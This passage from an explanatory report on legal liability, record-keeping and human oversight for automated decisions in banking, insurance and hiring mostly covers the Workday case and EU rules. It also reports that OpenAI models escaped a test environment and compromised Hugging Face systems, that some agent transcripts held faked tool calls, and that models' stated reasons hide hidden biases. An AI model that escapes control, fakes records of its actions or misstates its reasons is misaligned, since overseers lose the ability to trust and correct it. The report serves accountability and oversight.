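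An agent normally acts under someone's control, but Chang argues that a right of control is enough even if nobody exercises it. Employers can't see how Workday's models reach their results, but they can cancel the contract, turn off a feature, audit the results or override a rejection. Workday has argued that a related ruling on age discrimination relied on deference to a federal regulator, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Chang thinks the agent theory survives because "agent" has a long-established meaning in common law. California has since adopted a similar definition in its rules. Chang is arguing for a position, and the litigation has not yet settled the question.

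Products that only make recommendations are the hardest to classify. Chang would look at what recruiters actually do, and would treat the provider as having in effect made the decision if recruiters are free to reject a recommendation but almost never do. The insurer's figures on how often each role changes the previous role's output could therefore become evidence for or against the insurer.

In June 2026, the judge in the Workday case ruled on the claims under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that a provider can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are liable.

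In November, Workday asked the court to stop the more than 15,000 people who had joined the age-discrimination claim from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company contends that for most of them "there is no evidence" that its AI features ever scored or screened them. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and failures to reply from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

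The court will hear these arguments on 9 March 2027. It has not yet accepted them or decided whether the software discriminated. The dispute already shows that a rejected applicant can have a legal theory and a solvent defendant and still struggle to show that the software processed the application.

### Negligence moves to an earlier decision

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her harm. If a human loss adjuster never looked under the sink, most of the evidence is in one file, and a lawyer can ask the adjuster about it.

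When software decides claims, any carelessness probably happened months earlier and affected thousands of files. Perhaps the insurer never tested the model on handwritten invoices, or kept using it after complaints rose. The claimant needs test reports, version histories and complaint figures, and probably an expert to interpret them. She must also show that better testing would have changed the result in her own case. That is difficult if the model is usually right and she can't establish why it was wrong about her.

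Automation can help claimants by making patterns of error easier to find, since a single model may repeat one mistake in thousands of claims, while fifty adjusters tend to make different mistakes. If the insurer has measured how often its checking software misses real errors and ignored a bad result, that result would be powerful evidence against it. A legal department worried about creating such evidence still has good reason to measure, because a court could easily find that failing to test a system used on thousands of customers was itself careless.

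### Product liability covers injuries better than refusals

The revised EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, so a claim against the provider does not require proof of carelessness. The directive expressly covers software and AI, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that, under a correction to the text, the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. Older products remain under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

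The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Claimants gain the right to have evidence disclosed, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances, according to Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive*. These provisions address difficulties such as technical complexity, according to EUbusiness. They should considerably help someone injured by a faulty diagnostic program.

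The baker probably won't be compensated under the directive, which covers injury, including psychological harm, and damage to property, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that lose their users' money. A wrongful refusal of €40,000 is a financial loss, as is most of the harm people suffer when an institution denies them a loan, a benefit or an insurance payment. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under the directive either.

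These people have to rely on national law, where the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves claims based on contract or fault in place. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and argues for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament is divided. The rules the EU has updated so far apply to the defendant least likely to have refused the baker, and they cover a kind of harm she hasn't suffered.

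### Offences that need a guilty mind

Automation most weakens rules that require someone to have known a fact or recklessly ignored a risk. A loss adjuster who deliberately records a false cause for a leak may be committing fraud, but a model that its owners have tuned to reduce payouts could record the same false cause without anyone knowing it was false.

Companies have no minds, so courts attribute to them the knowledge of people who work there. English criminal law has traditionally relied mainly on the knowledge of senior people. US federal law can also use the knowledge of an ordinary employee who acts within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In both systems, automating a role removes a person whose knowledge a prosecutor might have used, but the loss is greater under the US rule because junior employees' knowledge counts too. Automation raises a related difficulty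 for command responsibility in armed forces, which requires that a subordinate committed a crime.

Courts can look at what the people behind a program knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine, the trading platform, had cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 knew the price was a mistake. The court examined what B2C2's programmer knew from the writing of the program up to the time of the trades, and found no such knowledge. This was a contract dispute, and the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same outputs. It is much less clear whose knowledge should count when a model has learned its behaviour from data, because no programmer chose that behaviour.

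Knowledge may also be split between companies. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* recounts that, before its 2024 ruling, the Mobley court asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employer might not know about the filter, and the vendor, which did know, would not be the one hiring. Courts can hold the vendor liable by treating it as the employer's agent, but only under statutes that cover agents.

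Recklessness is easier to establish if someone has given a warning. A director who reads that a model is inventing causes for leaks and leaves it running would find it hard to deny recklessness. In Robodebt, the compliance officer Colleen Taylor gave a written warning. If an institution automates the jobs in which people notice such problems, its directors may receive fewer warnings and can then truthfully say they didn't know. They may still be more to blame than their ignorance suggests. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who would not cheat when acting for themselves were quite willing to set a machine to favour profit.

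### What contracts can and cannot move

Providers and deployers usually divide the risk in their contract. The provider may agree to indemnify the deployer, which means repaying it for certain legal claims, but only up to a cap. Suppose a court orders an insurer to pay €5 million to customers whose insurance claims its software wrongly denied, and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, €400,000. The customers can still recover the full amount from the insurer, which bears €4.6 million of it.

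Chang approves of this arrangement, in which the law holds whoever made the decision liable and companies then negotiate who pays. It works less well when one side has little power to negotiate. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Companies also cannot use contracts to exclude their liability under the new EU product rules, as Reed Smith notes, and a software agreement does not take away the rights of a customer who never signed it.

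A contract's clauses about evidence may matter more for accountability than its clauses about money. The baker's bank could not reconstruct her February score because the provider had replaced the model in March and kept no copy. A better contract would have required the provider to preserve old versions, announce updates in advance, share test results and supply someone who could explain the system to a court. The bank had the most leverage to demand these terms before it signed.

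### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act assigns duties to both companies when a system is high-risk. This category includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so it would cover the baker if she trades in her own name. It does not include systems that handle ordinary home-insurance claims, however harmful a mistake might be.

Article 16 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes the provider responsible for building a system that meets the Act's requirements. The provider must run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, have the system's conformity assessed before sale and correct faults. *Article 26*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs it controls and tell people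 when it uses the system in decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

An institution can change from deployer to provider without intending to. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the baker's bank buys a general assistant to draft letters, and a year later the loan team starts using it to assess applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank may have all the provider's duties for a system it didn't build. An amendment of July 2026 specifies that the original provider will then have to supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly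 ruled out high-risk use, so a bank that ignored such a restriction would have to meet the provider's duties without that help.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe the process in which the system operates, and the deployer must update the assessment when that process changes. Moving a system from scoring applicants to approving them would therefore require an update, even if the software stayed the same.

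None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even once they do apply, the Act won't give the baker a right to compensation. If the bank breaches them, a regulator may fine it, and the baker may be able to use the breach as evidence of carelessness in a separate claim.

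### The nearest person and the named person

Institutions may blame individuals as much as before, even as individual fault gets harder to prove. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human can take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

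One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable readings. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that automation had left pilots with little practice in this kind of flying and then returned control to them at the worst moment. She doesn't deny that the pilots made serious mistakes, but she objects to dividing blame in a way that ignores how the designers and the airline had shaped the situation.

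The baker's manager is in a similar position, still formally the reviewer but with two hundred proposals to review each day. If the refusal turns out to be unlawful, the manager is on record as its reviewer.

A senior-manager regime is meant to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The UK introduced one for banks in 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. A firm must get the regulator's approval for each senior manager and file a statement of that person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager only if it shows that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in the job.

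An executive can be held personally responsible for outsourced technology. When TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. UK regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main supplier properly. The supplier ran much of the technology, but the officer had been responsible for checking that the supplier was ready. It is therefore much fairer to hold the officer responsible than a call-centre worker, and the same reasoning would apply to a director who buys a scoring model.

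The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a milder version of this idea, without personal penalties like the British ones. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code calls on providers of the most powerful models to allocate four responsibilities in advance: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

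Naming a manager has limits. Fining a director does not compensate the baker, and a firm could create a new crumple zone by naming someone with neither the budget nor the power to stop a system. The insurer should therefore name one person for each role on its map and another for the whole chain, and check that each can actually turn the software off.

The table below applies these doctrines to the insurer's seven roles. National laws differ, and a claim under the policy is usually simpler than one for negligence or discrimination.

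| Role automated | Who remains liable | What a claimant must now prove |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | The insurer, under the policy | That she reported the leak properly, perhaps from her own copy of the form |
| Fraud screener | The insurer; possibly the provider, where discrimination law covers agents | For discrimination, that the software screened her claim and puts a protected group at a disadvantage |
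| Loss adjuster | The insurer, under the policy; the provider only if a defect caused injury or damage, not for a wrong estimate | The cause and cost of the damage, perhaps without an inspection report |
| Coverage assessor | The insurer | That the policy covers the leak; for negligence, also that poor testing or monitoring caused her loss |
| Claims manager | The insurer; a named senior manager may also answer to the regulator | That the denial was wrong; the regulator, not the claimant, must prove the manager's failure |
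| Customer correspondent | The insurer, for misleading statements | That the message was wrong and that she reasonably relied on it and lost money |
| Appeals handler | The insurer | That the original denial was wrong, before an ombudsman or court if the software only repeats it |

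## Keeping records from which a single decision can be reconstructed

A claimant who must prove that software screened her claim, or that poor testing caused her loss, depends on records that only the institution or its provider holds. To test whether those records are good enough, someone from outside can pick one decision from last year and try to answer five questions from the files alone:

- What information did the system have about this person?
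- Which version of the system applied that day, and with which thresholds?
- What did the system propose?
- What did any human reviewer do with the proposal?
- Who had approved that configuration, and on what evidence?

The outsider may ask staff where a file is, but not what they remember. Using an old decision matters because staff leave and suppliers update their products.

Records should let someone evaluate a decision as well as replay it, a distinction Solozobov (2026) draws in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*. In one of the paper's examples, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, just under the 0.75 threshold for review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator needs the score and the threshold, but also the reasons for setting the threshold at 0.75 for that type of payment.

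### One good record and one bad one

Here are two records that the baker's bank might have kept of her refusal in February.

| Field | Complete record | Deficient record |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 4471, 12 February, 10:42 | Application 4471, 12 February |
| Inputs | Copies of the account feed, tax returns and credit report as they stood that morning | "Bank data, credit report" |
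| Version | Scoring model 3.2, with the provider's build number | "Scoring model (latest)" |
| Threshold | Refuse below 620; raised from 600 on 9 January | Blank |
| Output | Score 611, proposal to refuse | "Refuse" |
| Human review | Manager's name; saw the score and a summary, not the account feed; opened 10:58, confirmed 10:59 | "Reviewed: yes" |
| Reasons sent | Copy of the letter, and the rule that chose its wording | "Standard letter" |
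| Approval | Head of credit risk approved the version and cut-off on 8 January; test report attached | Blank |
| Hand-offs | One case number from the account feed to the letter | Separate numbers in three systems |
| Appeal | 3 June, re-run on archived version 3.2, score 611 | 3 June, re-run on current model, refused |

The complete record is unflattering to the bank because it shows that the baker's score would have passed five weeks earlier, and that the manager spent about a minute on the review and never saw her account. The deficient record looks tidier and would satisfy an inspector who only wanted evidence of human review.

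Records can easily omit who reviewed a decision. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed logging partly to prepare for the EU AI Act. The company could trace its calls to a language model, but the log identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who had checked the result. Fixing this would have meant changing the login system and might have raised privacy problems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly considers an organisation chart insufficient proof of oversight. It wants to see the named reviewer, their authority, what triggers an intervention, where they can escalate a problem and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

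*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a checklist for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, also flags logs that staff keep by hand or that cover only a sample of cases. If a log records only every tenth decision, about nine in ten decisions cannot be reconstructed from it.

Technical protection against tampering helps less than it may appear to. Some systems store a hash, a short fingerprint of a document that changes if anyone alters the text. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) keeps only hashes of its exchanges with a model by default, to limit the data it holds. A hash can prove that a surviving copy is genuine, but it can't restore the baker's file if the bank deletes it. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid digital signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since. The record may still be false or incomplete, and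 someone can still delete it.

### What goes missing as roles are automated

The bank's old records were partly a by-product of people's work. A loan officer who wrote "takings down since September, applicant blames roadworks" was preparing a recommendation, but the note could also serve as evidence in an appeal. If a scoring model replaces the officer and produces only a number, somebody has to decide to record the information that used to end up in the file anyway.

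The evidence a decision leaves depends on the kind of software that made it. Solozobov compares four designs against six groups of evidence and concludes that a system of written rules supplies five of them almost automatically, a learned model far fewer, and a group of AI agents none in full. These scores come from analysing the designs, not real investigations, so the ranking is more persuasive than the numbers. The ranking fits the example of Dutch student grants, where a court could examine the programmed rule on travel expenses.

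A second difficulty is that providers may treat a model's inner workings as a trade secret. The bank can still record everything it sends and receives, but it is harder to record which version of the model answered. Many services let customers request the "latest" model under a name that stays the same while the model behind it changes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used such a name, and its main runs didn't log the version. The version is known only because a separate test that day recorded it. A loan department could easily make the same omission. Even a fixed name may not be enough, since *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) warns that a provider can change the model or infrastructure behind it.

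AI agents that pass work to one another create gaps between logs. Suppose the insurer's claims agent asks a second agent to examine photographs of a leak. The claims agent records "consistent with gradual damage", but not that the second agent received only three of the eight photographs. Both logs may be accurate, but the customer still couldn't find out why the insurer denied her claim. Kainan and Hershman propose giving every agent session an identifier, recording which session started it, and linking all the sessions to the final outcome and a named owner. They also provide separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. They designed this for software development and don't report results from using it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that no shared mechanism exists for putting the evidence together when the agents belong to different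 companies.

An agent shouldn't write the only record of its own conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kainan and Hershman cite a review that found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face still pieced together about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben argues that the process that takes an action should never be its sole approver and auditor. For the insurer, that means keeping logs where its agents can't edit them.

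### Why running the file again may not settle it

If the bank has kept the inputs and the model, it can rerun the baker's file with many scoring models, but this often doesn't work with language models.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and usually picks among them with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same request should give the same answer. However, providers process requests from many customers in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a change in batch size can change how the computer does its sums, and therefore how it rounds them. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

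*GYROval* (2026) recounts a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers ran one request alone and then in four kinds of batch. Three of the batched outputs matched the original and one diverged at the 58th token, which shows that batching can change an output but not how often it does.

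The variation is greatest in borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Overall scores can hide this variation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a language model judged the same answers twice under identical conditions, and 21.2% of individual outcomes changed while the overall score stayed stable. The study compared two systems chosen because they were closely matched, so the figure would probably be lower for clear-cut cases.

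Getting the same result on every run today also doesn't establish what the system decided in February. In a credit experiment in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026), each frozen version of a model repeated its own score and action in all ten runs, but a later version could fail to reproduce an earlier version's decision on the same applicant.

Engineers can make a language model's outputs repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows the model by about 34% on average, which a bank making a few hundred loan decisions a day could probably tolerate if it ran its own model. Whether or not it does this, the bank should save the original output. It can then use re-runs to measure how much the decision depended on chance. If the archived model approves the baker in 45 runs out of 100, her refusal was close to a coin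 toss, which the bank could not have learned from the single logged output.

### Whether the model's reasons are the real ones

Several recent studies suggest that a language model's stated reasons for a decision are a poor substitute for a loan officer's note. A bank may be tempted to file these reasons instead, because the model can supply a paragraph of them with every decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job interviews, loans and university places. They produced pairs of applications meant to differ in one respect and looked for flipped decisions. They called a factor hidden if it systematically shifted decisions in one direction and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often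 than those with a majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. Two other models favoured formally written applications by three to four percentage points, which might disadvantage applicants who write plainly.

Some of these pairs may have differed in more than the intended factor, so the direction of a bias is less certain than the fact that the reasons didn't mention it. The method does seem able to find hidden factors, since it detected 34 of the 40 preferences that Arcuschin and colleagues secretly planted in a model.

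Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, found the same gap between what influenced a recommendation and the reasons given for it in 40,068 recommendations of invented doctors. A female name raised a doctor's chance of being recommended by 2.5 percentage points, but at most 0.03% of the stated reasons mentioned gender or ethnicity. Most of the models tested were small.

The most favourable evidence comes from *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026), which planted hints to wrong answers in exam questions given to eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All eleven sometimes followed a plain hint, often without mentioning it. When a hint took calculation to decode, most models rarely followed it without disclosing it, because they generally had to work it out in their written reasoning. This is encouraging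 for catching complicated misconduct. But noticing an applicant's religion or writing style takes no calculation, so loan decisions are probably closer to the plain-hint cases, where models often didn't mention what had influenced them.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring, but doesn't explain a decision without further checks. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports one such check. When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option was that the option's profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one group of three small models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but there was no clear effect in a second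 group. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the original profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

The bank could run the same check on its letters. If it tells the baker that two bad months caused the refusal, it can replace those months with ordinary ones and run the archived model several times. If every run still ends in a refusal, the letter's explanation is incomplete or wrong.

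### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require some record-keeping for high-risk systems, including credit scoring from December 2027. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale and during use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, sets the same minimum for deployers, and banks must keep theirs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

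The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, so a lender's log could arguably comply without recording the cut-off score or the manager's name.

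Six months is also short. If no other law required longer, the bank could delete the baker's February log in August, and an outsider testing last year's decisions would have no logs to examine. The duty covers only logs under the institution's control, which may not include those on a provider's servers. Data protection law may limit how long the bank can keep personal details, so the bank should decide in advance how long to keep them and justify that period, which should ideally be at least as long as customers have to bring a claim.

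*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs record inputs, outputs and errors but omit who delegated what, whether anyone exercised oversight and who was responsible for the final decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that a person could have overseen the decision effectively.

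### How many files to check

Good records make it possible to estimate how often decisions go wrong. The insurer can draw claims at random and have an experienced adjuster rework each one. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random files would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%.

If the adjuster finds no errors in 300 files, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, with 95% confidence. For *n* files with no errors, the limit is about 3/*n*. If the adjuster finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

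An error rate below 1% may not be very reassuring, since an insurer that decides 100,000 claims a year could still be getting nearly 1,000 wrong. To support a rate below 0.1%, it would have to check about 3,000 files and find no errors. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 300 files would contain no errors about 74% of the time.

Error rates are even harder to estimate for small groups of claims. Suppose 2% of claims include handwritten invoices. A random sample of 300 claims will contain about six of them, and finding no errors in those six is compatible with an error rate as high as 39% for the group. The insurer would have to draw about 15,000 random files to get 300 with handwritten invoices, so it should sample that group directly.

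It then has to weight the results by each group's share of all cases. If handwritten cases are 2% of the total, and the adjuster finds 30 errors in 300 of them and 3 in 300 others, the overall error rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%, not 33 out of 600, or 5.5%.

A clean sample of 300 supports an error rate below about 1% only if the adjuster catches every error and the system stays the same. If she catches only 80% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.2%. If the insurer spreads the 300 checks evenly over a year and changes the model at the end of September, only 75 apply to the new version, and its limit is about 4%. Files that nobody can reconstruct should count as failures, because leaving them out would favour the decisions with the worst records.

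Sampling files won't reveal a gradual change in what the institution permits. DeBardeleben recommends also reviewing sequences of actions, since each step can look reasonable while the system's authority grows. The bank could do this simply by reading every approved cut-off score in order.

### The case that software is easier to audit

Automation can also improve the evidence. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that people's decisions are often harder to examine than an algorithm's. A loan officer who discriminates may hide it or not realise it, so questioning her may not settle whether she did. An auditor can give an algorithm the same application under two different names and compare the results. Someone also has to choose what the algorithm should predict and from which data, and an investigator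 can examine those choices.

Experiments on people show how much easier it is to test a model by re-running cases. Gillani and Baig cite a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which résumés with names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The study was strong evidence about employers in general, but it couldn't show why one employer had rejected one applicant. By contrast, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) breaks down the hiring decisions of 29 models into the weight each gave to qualifications and to demographic traits. A loan officer would notice if she were given 2,500 pairs of nearly identical files. Re-running cases also let researchers catch models omitting their real reasons.

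Kleinberg and his co-authors' argument depends on rules that make institutions preserve the training data, the objective and the model itself, and let outsiders examine them. In the baker's case, an auditor would need the February version of the model, its cut-off score, her original inputs and permission to run thousands of variations. That is impossible if the provider replaced the model in March and kept no copy. Even when the material exists, getting it may take court orders, as it did for documents in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's denials of care. Testing for discrimination also requires data about the groups concerned, and the data that the plaintiffs obtained in the Workday case didn't include age.

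Re-running the model tests only the model, so it can't show what the manager would have done with a different proposal. It also covers only the factors that somebody thinks to vary, a limit that Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. An auditor could change the baker's name, religion and writing style in thousands of runs and never learn about the roadworks, because nobody had entered them in the data.

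## Testing whether a human reviewer still exercises judgment

The bank's complete record shows who reviewed its decision to refuse the baker, but not whether the manager exercised meaningful human judgment. The manager had the authority to decide differently, but spent only about a minute on the file and never saw the baker's account.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way, as being refused a loan can. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

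A bank could get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "confirm". European regulators addressed this in 2018 guidance that requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). The reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The baker's manager would probably fail the data requirement. But the guidance sets no minimum review time and gives no method for testing a reviewer.

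Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right with a list of situations in which companies may automate decisions, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a lender could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The EU's data protection authorities replied in February 2026 that the prohibition should stay. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), an April compromise among national governments kept the prohibition but adopted the looser reading of "necessary". The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament still had no position, so nothing had become law.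 If the looser reading is adopted, the baker's bank could use an automated system to refuse her even if a loan officer was available to decide, as long as it let her ask for a human afterwards.

Since 5 February 2026, the UK has generally allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, instead of banning them with exceptions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the legal publisher Chambers, meaningful involvement requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The ICO consulted on more detailed guidance until 29 May and planned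 to finish it in the summer, according to Hogan Lovells (2026).

Many employers would have trouble passing even this short test. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which doesn't apply yet, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it. Like the deployer's duty to assign competent people, this requirement mostly concerns what a reviewer can do. A bank with a trained manager and a working override button could arguably comply even if the manager never pressed it.

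Green points out that restricting "solely" automated decisions gives institutions a reason to add a superficial reviewer. The UK's reform weakens that incentive by letting lenders automate openly, but some incentive remains because the safeguards still don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

### How well people check machines

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official materials on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen relied on officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. Green then reviewed the research on how people use algorithms and found little evidence that any of the three approaches works.

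Human reviewers may stop exercising judgment partly because of automation bias, which makes people accept a system's wrong advice and miss problems when it raises no alert. Training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green cites a case in which London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

American judges too often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased detention, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Besides deferring too much, reviewers are bad at telling which proposals to reject, and urging them to disagree more often won't fix that.

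Green cites experiments in which explanations, a popular remedy, made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews similar findings from healthcare, where detailed explanations can overload clinicians and lead them to take mental shortcuts.

The best counterexample comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault had produced wrong scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The screeners could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records, whereas the baker's manager had only the score and a summary.

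These studies are now fairly old, as is the largest attempt to combine such results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. These losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision rather than creating something.

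Today's systems are much stronger than the ones in those experiments, so the second situation is probably more common now. That weakens the case for a reviewer who sees only the data the model sees. It doesn't weaken the case for a reviewer who knows something the model doesn't, such as the roadworks.

Experiments from 2025 suggest that professional experience and training offer limited protection against deferring to a biased AI. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants of different races. Without AI, they chose each group equally often, but when a simulated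 AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time.

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half received advice from a language model that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received advice without the errors. The first group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower. All three experiments were short and used invented cases, so they can't show how a reviewer behaves after a year on the job. Practice might improve a reviewer's judgment, but boredom and productivity targets could easily make it worse.

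### Loss of skill

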